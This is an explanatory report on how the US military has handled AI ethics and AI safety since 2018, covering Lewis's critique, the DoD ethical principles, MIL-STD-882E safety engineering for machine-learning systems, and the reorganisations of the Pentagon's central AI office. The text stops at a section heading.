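# AI ethics commitments and AI safety work in the US military

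## What did the US military promise about AI safety, and what gap is alleged?

Since 2018, the US Department of Defense has promised to lead in both the ethics and the safety of military artificial intelligence (AI). The department, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, uses AI for jobs ranging from predicting when aircraft parts will fail to identifying objects in surveillance imagery. Its officials counted 378 uses as of February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

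In 2019 the analyst Larry Lewis accused the Pentagon of keeping only half of that promise. Lewis works at CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, and was previously the State Department's senior adviser on civilian protection. He said the Pentagon had worked on ethics through expert panels and a draft code, but had done little about safety specific to AI. His charge is rather hard to test, partly because the terms "ethics" and "safety" overlap and partly because the department later combined them in a single programme, Responsible AI.

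### Ethics, safety and a misread ambulance

Suppose a program scans drone video and marks vehicles that look like enemy troop carriers. Lawyers have confirmed that troop carriers are lawful targets, and an officer must approve every strike and answer for the decision. These safeguards cover most of what people mean by the ethics of military AI. The program may still mark an ambulance as a troop carrier, perhaps because its developers trained it on very few pictures of ambulances, or on none taken from above through dust. The officer has less than a minute to look at a red box on a screen, and approves the strike. It kills the people in the ambulance, although nobody chose to do anything wrong.

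The ambulance is hypothetical, but militaries have made this kind of mistake. *AI Safety* (Lewis, 2019), the CNA report that alleged the gap, draws on past incidents to list the common ways armed forces accidentally kill civilians. One is failing to recognise that a target, or something beside it, has protected status, as medical facilities and humanitarian vehicles do. The report also describes a friendly-fire case from Iraq in 2003, when the software of an Army Patriot missile battery mistook a Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator approved without looking closely at the other available information, and the battery shot the aircraft down.

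AI ethics here concerns whether a military use of AI is right, lawful and accountable. AI safety is the prevention of unintended harm: civilian deaths, friendly fire ("fratricide" in military usage) and accidental escalation, as when an unmanned aircraft strays over a contested border and the other side takes it for an attack. Lewis drew the distinction in similar terms in *AI Safety*, a later article for a wider readership in War on the Rocks. The article opens with an example of AI that could be safe in this sense but still unethical. Chinese officials had reportedly used algorithms to help decide which Uighurs to detain. Using such software would be an abuse even if it worked exactly as its makers intended.

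Molloy (2021), in *Project Governance for Defense Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, lists "technical safety" first among *ethical* risks, arguing that nobody can ethically use a system without knowing well enough what it will do. This view has some merit, and Lewis also mixes the categories by listing bias, which most people would call an ethical matter, under the general safety risks of AI. But Lewis's argument depends less on the definitions than on the fact that the two kinds of work need different people. Lawyers and ethicists can settle who must approve a strike. Finding the missing ambulance pictures takes people who know how image classifiers fail, and others who know what an operator does under pressure. A department could adopt Molloy's classification in full and still do only the work that suits an ethics panel.

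In civilian debate, "AI safety" often also covers the danger that very capable systems might escape human control. Lewis set this aside in 2019 because he thought general-purpose AI was decades off, if it was possible at all. His forecast is dated, since by 2026 the uses GAO examined included agentic AI, software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, but his list of harms does not depend on it.

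### The commitments, 2018 to 2023

Patrick Shanahan, then deputy secretary, approved the department's AI strategy in June 2018. The strategy itself is classified. The public had to wait for an unclassified summary until 12 February 2019, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils strategy for military adoption of artificial intelligence* (2019). In that summary the Department of Defense named "leading in military ethics and AI safety" as one of its main areas of work. (Lewis counts four such areas, which matches the detailed chapters; the overview in the same document has five.)

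The department made six commitments under that heading. It would write principles for AI ethics and safety. It would fund research into systems that have fewer accidents, better resist hacking and deliberate deception, surprise their users less and are less biased. As part of the same effort, it would study the "emergent effects" that appear when two or more such systems interact, and would "pioneer" and share new ways of testing AI. It would keep funding explainable AI, meaning systems whose users can see the basis for an output. The other three commitments were to hold an open international dialogue on AI research to lower the risk of miscalculation, to press for global guidelines on military AI, and to look for ways of using AI to spare civilians.

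The six commitments are more about safety than ethics. Only the work on principles is mainly about ethics, and even its title includes safety. The published summary gives no date, funding amount or measure of success for any of the six. The department gave the job of "facilitating" ethics and safety to the new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, whose first priority was getting AI into use quickly. It cited Directive 3000.09, its 2012 policy on autonomy in weapon systems, as an example of existing guidance.

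The principles came first. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, spent 15 months consulting on them. The Defense Innovation Board's *DIB AI Principles supporting document* gives an idea of the scale: 13 meetings of a working group that included partner countries, two practical exercises with Pentagon staff, and dozens of interviews with academics, ethicists and lawyers. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted five AI Ethical Principles in February 2020. Their wording, from the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, comes down to this:

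| Principle | What the department undertook | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff use judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop and use | Ethics |
| Equitable | Staff take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Both |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology; others can audit its methods, data sources and design | Both |
| Reliable | Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life | Safety |
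| Governable | Each system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or switch off one that misbehaves | Safety |

The "reliable" and "governable" principles are in effect safety requirements. To meet the reliable principle, the developers of the vehicle-spotting program would have to state where and for what it is meant to work, and then test it there, including on ambulances. To meet the governable principle, a unit that saw the program making mistakes would need a way to take it out of service. The most prominent product of the ethics effort therefore contains the department's clearest promises on safety, which is evidence against any simple version of Lewis's charge.

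The principles set no thresholds. Molloy complained that the Board's work offers guideposts without necessarily yielding controls that a project manager could apply. Reliability is the clearest case, because no system can fail that principle until someone picks a number and a way of measuring it. One possible standard is "as good as a person", but Molloy shows that this is hard to demonstrate even for self-driving cars, which have plentiful data. The United States had 1.16 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2016. To show with 95 per cent assurance that it matches that record, a driverless car would have to cover about 255 million miles without an accident (roughly three divided by the death rate). A program that must recognise a Russian T-90 tank has far fewer encounters to learn from or be tested on, and soldiers' own error rate in combat is hard to measure.

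Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary from 2021, tried to turn the principles into a programme. In a memorandum of 26 May 2021 to senior leaders, the Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed all five and set out six "foundational tenets" for Responsible AI:

- governance, meaning oversight and accountability at every level;
- "warfighter trust", which covers training and also a framework for testing, with live monitoring, measures of how confident an algorithm is, and feedback from users;
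- a product and acquisition lifecycle in which engineers manage risk from design onwards;
- requirements validation, so that the senior officers who approve what a new system must do write Responsible AI into it;
- an "ecosystem" of allies, companies and universities;
- a workforce with the right skills.

This scheme includes safety engineering, chiefly under trust, lifecycle and requirements. The orders with deadlines were administrative, which may be a sensible place to start, but none required anyone to test or fix a system. Hicks wanted members named to a working council within 14 days, training for them within 30 days after that, a report on acquisition within 120 days, a presentation on staffing by 1 October, and a finished plan within 150 days.

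The finished plan was due in late October 2021 and came out in 2022 as the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. In it, the department set itself 64 tasks, or "lines of effort", sorted them by tenet and assigned each to an office. GAO notes that the department left the armed services and agencies to find their own staff and resources for their share. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that even the central office overseeing the effort had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

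The last of these commitments was an international one, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department launched in February 2023 and other governments began to endorse that November. It is not legally binding. Governments that endorse it undertake, among other things, to give military AI explicit and well-defined uses, to test it rigorously within them, and to build in safeguards such as the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. These terms clearly draw on "reliable" and "governable", the two safety requirements the United States had set for itself and was, by 2023, asking other countries to accept. Also in November 2023, the Defense Department replaced its 2018 strategy with a broader one on data and AI, according to GAO. The new strategy retained responsible AI. The secretary's strategy of January 2026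 kept the phrase but changed its meaning.

### Lewis's case

Lewis wrote the CNA report for the office of the Chief of Naval Operations in September 2019. He said that safety can look like "the forgotten stepchild of ethics". The prestigious Defense Innovation Board was still drafting ethics principles for the department, and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had said publicly that it wanted ethicists on its staff. The department's strategy mentioned safety, but Lewis found no comparable step to support it. He adds that members of the public who commented at the Board's own events had raised civilian deaths, friendly fire and accidental escalation as major concerns, which are safety issues that the department was addressing under the heading of ethics.

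A revised version in October softened this passage. Lewis had first written that a focus on ethics "will not address these issues in a satisfactory manner". The revised wording, on CNA's page for the report, is that a focus on ethics "will not necessarily address" them. The revised claim is more defensible, and the reliable and governable principles supported it a few months later.

Lewis argues that the Pentagon's safety measures do not add up to "a comprehensive approach" for finding AI's risks and dealing with them one by one, though he does not accuse it of carelessness. The armed forces test their systems for reliability and safety, and lawyers review weapons against the law of war, a process whose slowness surprises visitors from Silicon Valley. Lewis also credits the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, with its programme on explainable AI, which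 should help engineers find out why a system went wrong and correct it. His CNA report also mentions the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center's work on cyber security.

The dispute depends on whether ordinary testing and review are good enough for AI. If they are, the lack of special measures proves very little. Lewis thinks they are not, partly for technical reasons. Machine-learning systems find patterns in large amounts of data in ways that people cannot follow, so a tester cannot predict a system's behavior from its design. The engineers who built AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, did not know what move it would make next. Tiny changes to an image, sometimes too small to see, can make a classifier name the wrong object, and an enemy could plant such weaknesses in the training data without touching the weapon. Operators may also trust a system they have seen fail.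 Lewis cites an experiment at the Georgia Tech Research Institute in which 40 people watched a guide robot go the wrong way, turn in circles or shut down. When an apparent emergency followed, all of them trusted it to lead them out.

Lewis therefore divides the risks into two groups that call for different remedies. Bias, unpredictability and tampering come with the technology itself, and the Navy lacks the expertise to study them alone. By then, the five largest American technology companies were spending about 15 times as much on research and development as the federal government spent on information technology research, up from six times in 2010. Lewis therefore wants the Navy to learn from industry and universities. He wants the military itself to work out the risks of particular military uses, such as autonomous weapons and decision-making aids, because nobody else knows the missions.

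In the War on the Rocks article, Lewis frames the complaint as two broken promises, one to address the risks peculiar to AI, made in the 2018 strategy, and one to use AI to protect people. American diplomats had argued in a 2017 position paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that such technology could spare civilians, and the Pentagon said much the same in the strategy. Lewis, who sat on the delegation, says the position was sincere but was not followed up. Drawing on CNA's study of the causes of more than 1,000 incidents of civilian harm, he proposes specific uses: software that watches a target area for a change in the number of people at risk, image processing that helps to identify hospitals, data mining to locate the water and power supplies civilians depend on, and training that adapts to soldiers' mistakes. The second promise is easy to overlook because it concerns AI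 as a remedy, but it sets a harder standard, since a military could make all its AI safe without using any of it to protect civilians.

He recommends mostly organisational changes to the Navy. He says it should name a point of responsibility for AI safety, because the problem cuts across technical and operational commands and none of them will otherwise take responsibility for it. He also wants a senior board to examine how AI will change the Navy's work, modelled on one the Marine Corps set up in 1956 to rethink itself for the atomic age. Finally, he says the Navy should run regular experiments without waiting for finished technology. The German army rehearsed tank warfare with ordinary vehicles, and the Marines formed a squadron to work out helicopter tactics before they had a helicopter.

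Lewis gives the example of an experiment with autonomous boats guarding a port, which might compare ways of reducing the danger to innocent vessels. The boats could give a warning or try to disable an intruder before using lethal force. They could risk moving closer for a better look because they carry no crew. They could also return home if jamming cut their link to a human supervisor. Lewis insists that each trial end in a rigorous assessment, with data on where and why the combination of people and machine failed, because an observer's approval teaches little. CNA makes its living from experiments and assessments, so it could benefit from this advice, though that hardly makes the advice bad.

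Lewis uses an example from Afghanistan to answer the objection that safety will slow the military down. Concern about civilian deaths led special operations forces there to re-examine how they chose targets. Their rate of civilian casualties fell and their rate of successful missions rose, because the same flaws in the process had been causing both civilian deaths and failed missions. This is a good example, but it is a single case without figures, and it concerns targeting by humans. It doesn't establish whether testing an AI system would bring similar benefits.

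The charge also has weaknesses. Lewis was judging a strategy whose public summary was seven months old. He contrasted two visible steps on ethics with a lack of steps on safety, which is hard to document from outside, particularly in a department that does much of its engineering inside individual weapons programmes and keeps a good deal of it secret.

Hicks, the department's second-ranking official, lent support to this allegation weeks after signing the 2021 memorandum. At a technology conference run by the news site Defense One (2021), she said of testing and evaluation that "there is not a lot happening in terms of safety", whether in business, in government or abroad. According to a report of her remarks reposted by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, she saw this as an opportunity for the department, which had led on principles, to lead on safety as well. She was describing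 the whole field, not just the Pentagon, but she did not claim that the department had already taken the lead on safety, three years after the strategy.

### Four tests

More announcements could not show whether the US military took the lead on AI safety afterwards. Lewis asked for someone to be in charge and for serious testing. A working safety effort would probably also leave evidence of funding and outside scrutiny.

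1. A staffed office. Somebody has AI safety as their job and has people to do it with. A box on an organisation chart with empty posts inside it counts for little.
2. An identifiable budget. Weapons programmes pay for some safety work out of their general funds, so a missing budget line does not prove that the work is missing. It does mean that nobody can defend the sum, or notice when it shrinks.
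3. Testing that can stop or change a system. A test that ends in a report on a shelf would not have helped the people in the ambulance. Somebody has to be able to hold the program back, or restrict where units may use it, until its makers have fixed the fault.
4. Reporting that others can check. Congress, its auditors or the public should be able to compare what the department claims with some record of what happened, such as how often the program mistook protected vehicles for targets and what its owners did about it.

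## What does safety engineering for a military AI system involve?

The US military used system safety, a method for making dangerous machines safer, long before it used machine learning. Engineers identify the ways a system could cause harm, rate each one, reduce the risk, and have a named official accept whatever risk remains. The military standard MIL-STD-882 sets the rules for both software and hardware. The current edition, E, is the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), amended once, in 2023. The Department of the Air Force (2026) cited the amended text that May in safety instructions for a test complex.

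"Safety" in this tradition means freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, lost equipment or environmental damage. AI companies now use the word more loosely, as Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025).

### From hazard to signature

Suppose a programme office applied the standard to the drone-video program that mistook an ambulance for a troop carrier. Its staff would first write a plan for managing hazards and open a log to track each one. They would then list the hazards by examining the hardware, the software, its users and the places they use it, and accidents involving similar systems. One entry might be "program marks a protected vehicle as a troop carrier".

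Next they would rate the severity of the harm as negligible, marginal, critical or catastrophic. Anything that could kill someone or cause a loss of $10 million or more is catastrophic. The scale goes no higher, so an error that could start a war gets the same rating as one that could kill a single soldier. This limits the scale's usefulness for assessing accidental escalation, one of the harms Lewis worried about.

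Probability runs from "frequent" down to "improbable", which generally means less than one in a million. A table combines the two ratings into a level of risk. For a catastrophic hazard, the risk is high if engineers expect the accident to happen at least occasionally, serious if it is remote, and medium, never low, if it is improbable. Engineers can treat the risk as eliminated only if they remove the hazard altogether, and training or warnings do not count as removing it.

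The staff then choose controls in a fixed order of preference. For the ambulance, the options might be:

1. Remove the hazard by design. The unit uses the program to count traffic and never to suggest targets.
2. Change the design so that the accident is rarer or less severe. The developers retrain the program on ambulances filmed from above, in dust.
3. Add a device that interrupts the accident. The software withholds the red box until a different kind of sensor agrees.
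4. Add a warning. The screen alerts the officer when a vehicle looks unlike anything in the training pictures.
5. Rely on procedures, training, signs or protective equipment. The officer has orders to look for medical markings before approving a strike.

Human approval consists largely of procedure and training, so it ranks last among safeguards, although many people regard it as the main one for military AI. The Department of Defense tells engineers to avoid relying on procedure and training alone where the harm could be critical or catastrophic.

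Once the controls are in place, engineers must show that the controls work by test, analysis, demonstration or inspection. An official must then accept the remaining risk before the system exposes anyone to it. Separate acquisition instructions specify which official may accept each level of risk. If the risk is serious or high, a user representative of equal standing to that official must also agree.

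Civilians near a target have no such representative, but the department amended the standard with them in mind in September 2023. Hales (2023) reports in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the amendment added civilian harm to the standard's aims and definitions, and to the examples of requirements that programmes must identify.

The log stays open after the system enters service. Accident reports or complaints from users may reveal a new hazard, or show that a known one is more likely than the engineers had thought. An official then has to accept the revised risk.

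### How much work software needs

Engineers can often estimate how often a mechanical part will fail from the record of similar parts. The department accepts that this does not work for software, because programmers usually write it for one job and there is no such record. Engineers therefore consider how much control the software has over the hazard, instead of how likely it is to fail. They combine this degree of control with the severity of the hazard to get a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work.

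| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous: it controls hardware, and nobody can reliably step in before the harm | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous: it controls hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards, or it displays information that an operator must act on at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant: someone else must complete its commands, or it informs critical decisions, and several independent safeguards exist | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
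| 4. Influential: it informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator acting | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets how much evidence engineers need before they can judge the risk, but it does not measure the risk itself. Index 5 requires no safety work, and index 4 requires only tests aimed at safety. Index 3 requires deeper tests and an analysis of the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

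A programme may leave some of this work undone, but its staff must then record the software's contribution to risk as high at index 1, serious at index 2, medium at index 3 or low at index 4. The programme manager then decides whether to pay for the missing work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk.

*Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), by the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities (JS-SSA), turns the standard into 13 tasks. Engineers break the system into functions, work out what would happen if each one failed, and trace every safety requirement from the hazard behind it to the software that meets it. The guide warns buyers that the safety programme will probably fall short if the contract does not define the developer's safety tasks.

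### One program, two uses

The matrix has an odd-looking consequence. A program can come to need more safety work although nobody has changed it.

Suppose that the vehicle-spotting program is at first one of several inputs. An analyst watches the raw video, a radar on another aircraft tracks the vehicle, and the officer has ten minutes to compare the inputs and cannot order a strike if they conflict. The severity is catastrophic because a mistake could still kill people. But the program only informs the decision, and there are several independent checks on it, so it is in category 3. Together, the severity and category give an index of 2.

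Later, the unit loses its analyst and its radar support. The red box is now the only information the officer gets, and there are only seconds to check it. The program moves to category 2, which includes displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident. If there is too little time for anyone to step in, category 1 fits better. For a catastrophic hazard, both categories give an index of 1. The engineers now have to analyse the code as well, and the risk from unfinished work rises from serious to high. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) follows the same logic, treating category 3 as the safest that software can reach if it provides safety-critical information and a failure could be catastrophic.

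Much depends on whether the checks are independent. If the analyst sees the red box before looking at the video, or if the second sensor sits on the same drone in the same dust, the officer may have one source of information presented in three ways. The change of use also happens in the field, away from the engineers who keep the hazard log. Under JS-SSA, programmes should reassess hazards when operational use changes, but they can do so only if someone tells them about the change. Lange, Coronado and colleagues (2024), in *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems*, expect commanders to decide whether to use machine-learning models. A commander could therefore move a program to the most demanding index without knowing about the matrix.

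### What machine learning breaks

Extra rigour helps only if the extra work can find the fault. With ordinary software it often can, because reviewers can read the code and test whether each condition in a decision affects the result as it should. A neural network's answer depends on many numbers adjusted during training, and no line of code describes an ambulance, so engineers could read every line without learning that pictures were missing from the training data. Nagy and Sivapragasam say the computing time needed to test every possible input would make this almost impossible even for small systems. They conclude that engineers probably cannot complete the full set of tasks for a learned function that could cause a catastrophe.

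Under the rule on unfinished work, such a system would go forward as a high risk that somebody would have to accept. In the paper's rather bleak table of the people involved, the programme manager is "pressured to meet military requirement" and accepts the risk, while the person who uses the weapon assumes that it is safe. The table reflects the researchers' own view rather than survey data, but they work on Navy weapons and the Navy's ordnance safety office paid for the research.

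One recommendation is to give the AI less control over the hazard, which can move the system to a less demanding index. In *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, Nagy (2022) proposes that developers justify in writing the level of autonomy they chose and explain whether a person, or a guard made of conventional software or hardware, could check the AI's output. Limiting the AI in these ways is sensible, but it gives up some of the speed the military wanted from AI.

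The Navy researchers also drew up rigour tasks specifically for machine learning systems. They developed them using a hypothetical system of two robots delivering hazardous packages, in which handing a package to the wrong person counted as a catastrophe. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023), a Navy engineer's personal presentation, reports 14 such tasks, covering requirements through testing. Each consists of questions for the developers. The questions should catch careless work, but answering them all would not show how a network will handle an image unlike any in its training data.

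The lack of a specification causes trouble before anyone looks at code. *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a CNA study for the Office of Naval Research, collected 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems from hundreds of documents by supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons. One group is about recognising people and objects that the law protects. The researchers wrote them so that a buyer could turn each into a contract clause stating what the system "shall" do, and they wanted the department to make such requirements mandatory. This partly answers Molloy's complaint that the AI Ethical Principles give project managers nothing to apply, though someone still has to decide how often the program must recognise an ambulance, and in what weather.

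#### Training data and changed conditions

The program will meet the buyer's numerical target only if its training data resembles what it will encounter in use. Nagy calls this the "Achilles heel" of buying AI, and wrote in 2022 that no official guidance covered how much training data was enough, how good it had to be, or whether simulated data would do. Gaps in the data are more or less unavoidable. Nagy points out that if developers had an example of everything the program would ever encounter, they could write ordinary "if this, then that" code and would not need machine learning.

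As a remedy, Nagy proposes requiring the contractor to deliver an AI development plan. The plan would include tables of missing and sparse classes, the kinds of thing that the training data lacks or barely covers. Such a table might well have saved the ambulance if someone had thought to list ambulances as a class. *Weapon Systems Safety When Deploying AI Technology* (Berzins, 2021), a summary of work at the Naval Postgraduate School, lists ten research questions that were still open, including how to confirm that the data covers the events that matter. How many test cases a programme would need is a separate problem for the testing offices.

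Good data can also go out of date. A program trained to recognise vehicles in a desert may fail in a city, and an enemy can change the conditions on purpose. Risk analysts usually assume that the probability of an accident stays the same over time. Berzins objected that this makes little sense for a navy, because hostile action is far more likely in war than in peace, and found no form of risk analysis that allowed for the difference. The Naval Postgraduate School team also studied adversarial examples, the doctored inputs that Lewis had warned about. One software library contained 50 ways of making them. The team developed a defence that worked better than earlier ones, but still judged that nobody had a viable solution.

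Nagy, writing a year later, accepts that adversarial attacks reduce confidence in a model but does not count them as a system safety issue. This may be because the standard defines a mishap as unintentional. That seems a poor reason to leave the attacks out of the hazard log, since an officer who fires on an ambulance that an enemy has made to look like a troop carrier does not intend to hit an ambulance.

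#### Updates and operators

Retraining a program to fix a fault weakens the evidence that it was safe. Officials accept the risk of a particular configuration, and retraining changes that configuration. When programmers repair ordinary software, they can usually say which parts they changed and concentrate their tests on those. But when developers add ambulance pictures to a network's training set, the new network may also answer differently about buses. A team that updates its model every month could therefore spend most of its time repeating old tests.

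Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, reports that the safety office of the Army's Aviation and Missile Command had begun to rewrite its software safety regulation for AI, including the criteria for judging software changes and the way engineers set the level of rigour. The office also wanted the commands that receive an AI system to monitor it in use and report back. Jin and Kapusta (2025) propose a framework for the whole department that rests on explicit claims about a system, with evidence for each claim and continuing oversight. In principle, this should make it easier to see which claims an update has undermined, but it does not determine how much retesting is enough.

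Green notes that an AI system can also fail because its operators trust it too much, lose trust in it or simply ignore it. Berzins and colleagues were surprised to find that a major cause of accidents with automatic controls, such as autopilots, was that the machine met something it could not handle and gave control back to a person who had not been following events. People who mostly supervise also lose the skill of doing the job themselves. The team recommended that operators practise emergencies while the automatic system handles routine work, and that designers build in early warnings so that the most experienced person available can take over in time. But to give such a warning, the AI must recognise that it cannot handle a situation. How to achieve that and how to train the operators were two more of the ten open questions.

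#### Accidents without a broken part

Some accidents happen although every part works as its makers intended. Mutuel recommends system-theoretic process analysis for these cases. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and map who or what controls each process. They then consider four ways in which an action, or the lack of one, could be unsafe, and work out how each might come about. With the drone program, the four might look like this:

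- the program fails to flag a vehicle as protected;
- it marks an ambulance as a troop carrier;
- it corrects the label, but only after the officer has approved the strike;
- the red box stays on the screen after the camera has moved to another vehicle.

Only the first two are necessarily mistakes by the image classifier. A team that measured only the classifier's accuracy would miss the late correction and the lingering box. The Army tried the method on plans for future helicopters and the drones they would launch, counting noncombatants among those with something to lose. The method revealed missing connections between systems and produced new test cases. Mutuel calls this kind of analysis an avenue, not a complete solution, and it cannot predict how often the classifier will be wrong.

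### Review boards and an unfinished revision

Safety specialists outside the programme office also review weapons. Green lists reviews by the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board among a safety team's duties, and the Army's aviation and missile safety office runs a technical review panel for software. The services' specialists meet in a Joint Weapon Safety Working Group under a Department of Defense instruction on joint reviews of weapons and lasers.

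These reviewers face the same problem as the engineers. In Nagy and Sivapragasam's table, the Navy board member knows that an AI system affects safety but has no agreed set of rigour tasks to judge it against. The board can therefore insist on more evidence but has little basis for saying how much is enough. The researchers also ask how a programme should present its data so that reviewers from different technical backgrounds can interpret it correctly.

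The Air Force, which maintains MIL-STD-882 for the whole department, drafted a new edition, F, in January 2021. Green quotes its covering letter, in which the drafters called the existing guidance "woefully lacking" on AI and machine learning. They pointed out that software safety analysis had long assumed deterministic software, which gives the same output for the same input. They had begun work on a separate criticality matrix for AI. The letter strongly supports Lewis's argument, made less than two years earlier, that ordinary safety measures were not good enough for AI. It is also evidence that some people in the department were working on the problem.

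Procedural requirements then delayed the draft. In February 2021 the department's standards officials decided to set up a joint working group, which first had to consider whether an outside body's standard could replace MIL-STD-882, because federal agencies must use such standards where practical. Hales recounts that the group identified 31 candidates, found one worth a full evaluation and rejected it in December 2022. Its superiors then asked for a further search and an analysis of the gaps in edition E. The group expected the analysis to take two or three months from mid-2023. DeLuca and Vega (2024) report in *MIL-STD-882E* that by October 2024 the group had found 62 gaps and was still meeting to discuss them. The department could still revise the standard, cancel it or adopt another body's.

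The amendment on civilian harm moved much faster. The secretary of defense approved an action plan in August 2022 that set a deadline for it, and the department published the amendment 13 months later. Adding a definition is far simpler than inventing a way to analyse neural networks. But Hales lists no change to the software tables in that amendment, and the Air Force was still citing the amended edition E in May 2026. An engineer assessing the vehicle-spotting program would therefore still start from the 2012 matrix, more than five years after the drafters called the guidance inadequate.

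## Which offices answer for AI safety, and how much of their plan is done?

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, has led the department's AI work, including Responsible AI, since 2022. From September 2024 to October 2026, GAO audited the department's Responsible AI programme. It found a small staff, a coordinating council that had gone months without meeting, and a plan with almost half its tasks unfinished.

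### Three bosses in seven years

The department set up CDAO's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, in June 2018 under its chief information officer, who oversees computer systems. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025), the center's purpose was to "develop, mature, and transition" AI into operational use. It also coordinated AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year. Its first missions included disaster relief, troop health, office processes and predicting when equipment would need repair. A crew could die if a maintenance program missed a cracked rotor blade, even though this work seems less dangerous than targeting.

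In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the center to merge with three other offices, which handled data, analytics and digital services. The merged office, CDAO, opened in February 2022 and reported directly to her. Hicks gave it four functions: to lead strategy and policy, remove barriers to adopting AI, build digital infrastructure, and spread successful tools across the department. Safety was not one of its functions until a few months later, when the department put CDAO in charge of Responsible AI in the 2022 Pathway.

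For more than two years, it was unclear which responsibilities belonged to CDAO and which to other offices. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's...* (2024) found over 60 official documents that still named one of the four offices merged into CDAO as owner. CDAO's draft policies would have absorbed or cancelled six of those documents. CDAO and the chief information officer also disagreed about who was responsible for "digital infrastructure" because they understood the term differently.

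The deputy secretary had set a deadline of 1 June 2022 for a charter that would settle such questions, but it was still a draft in June 2024. Officials attributed the delay to the amount of consultation required and a staff shortage in the office that publishes policy. The charter, the Department of Defense's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), took effect on 18 November 2024, four days after the date on the Inspector General's report. Maher reported in *CDAO releases charter on AI policy and strategy* (2024) that the companion instruction was still to come.

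CDAO neither agreed nor disagreed with the Inspector General's recommendations. It accepted the investigators' concern that the department might be missing some of the benefits of AI, but wanted the report to blame the department's "siloed structure". The investigators declined because they had no evidence for that explanation. They had planned to examine how CDAO buys and builds AI products but postponed that work, so the evaluation does not cover whether any particular product was safe.

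DefenseScoop's *Pentagon's AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of 'efficiencies'* reports that CDAO lost many senior leaders and technical employees in 2025, as the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. CDAO also abolished its technology directorate, which was allocated more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. A CDAO official said this would have "minimal mission impact" because each of the other directorates has its own technical staff. The official would not say what had happened to the directorate's people, duties and investments, so outsiders cannot judge that claim. Whether the claim is true matters for safety because working out how an image classifier fails is technical work.

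CDAO's place in the department changed again nine months after the charter. On 14 August 2025 Steve Feinberg, Hicks's successor, made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion".

Former officials thought moving CDAO under the research office would sideline AI. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (a different Shanahan from the deputy secretary who approved the 2018 strategy), said it signaled to the armed forces that AI "isn't a priority". Radha Iyengar Plumb, a former head of CDAO, and Horowitz gave the fullest version of this argument in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025). They write that the department had made CDAO an equal of the research office because promising prototypes kept stalling before troops could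 use them. Under the research office, CDAO's work would again have to go through the normal, slow budget process.

Their worry has a precedent in the Defense Innovation Unit, which also once reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. Senior officials reportedly said that this arrangement had "impeded its influence". Congress later ordered the unit's director to report directly to the secretary.

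Feinberg said he wanted to unify AI work under one official, deliver it faster and bring research closer to operations. CDAO said the change would speed up AI adoption across the department. By May 2026, its acting principal deputy, Andrew Mapes, was saying in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move had made AI "more prominent" and relieved CDAO of having to run its own business office. The under secretary had cut the Pentagon's list of critical technology areas from 14 to six and kept AI on it. CDAO had also released GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial AI models.

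Everyone quoted here has run CDAO or its predecessor, served in the Pentagon or made the decision, so none of them is neutral. GenAI.mil is some evidence for Mapes, at least on speed. Both sides were arguing about speed, though Plumb and Horowitz also say that fast adoption and responsible use do not conflict, and that existing safeguards already protect against catastrophe. They do not discuss what would happen to the people who maintain those safeguards. One could argue that the move helps safety, since a research and engineering office ought to employ people who understand how these systems fail. Feinberg came closest to this argument when he said he hoped to bring research and operations together.

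### Ten posts and a dormant council

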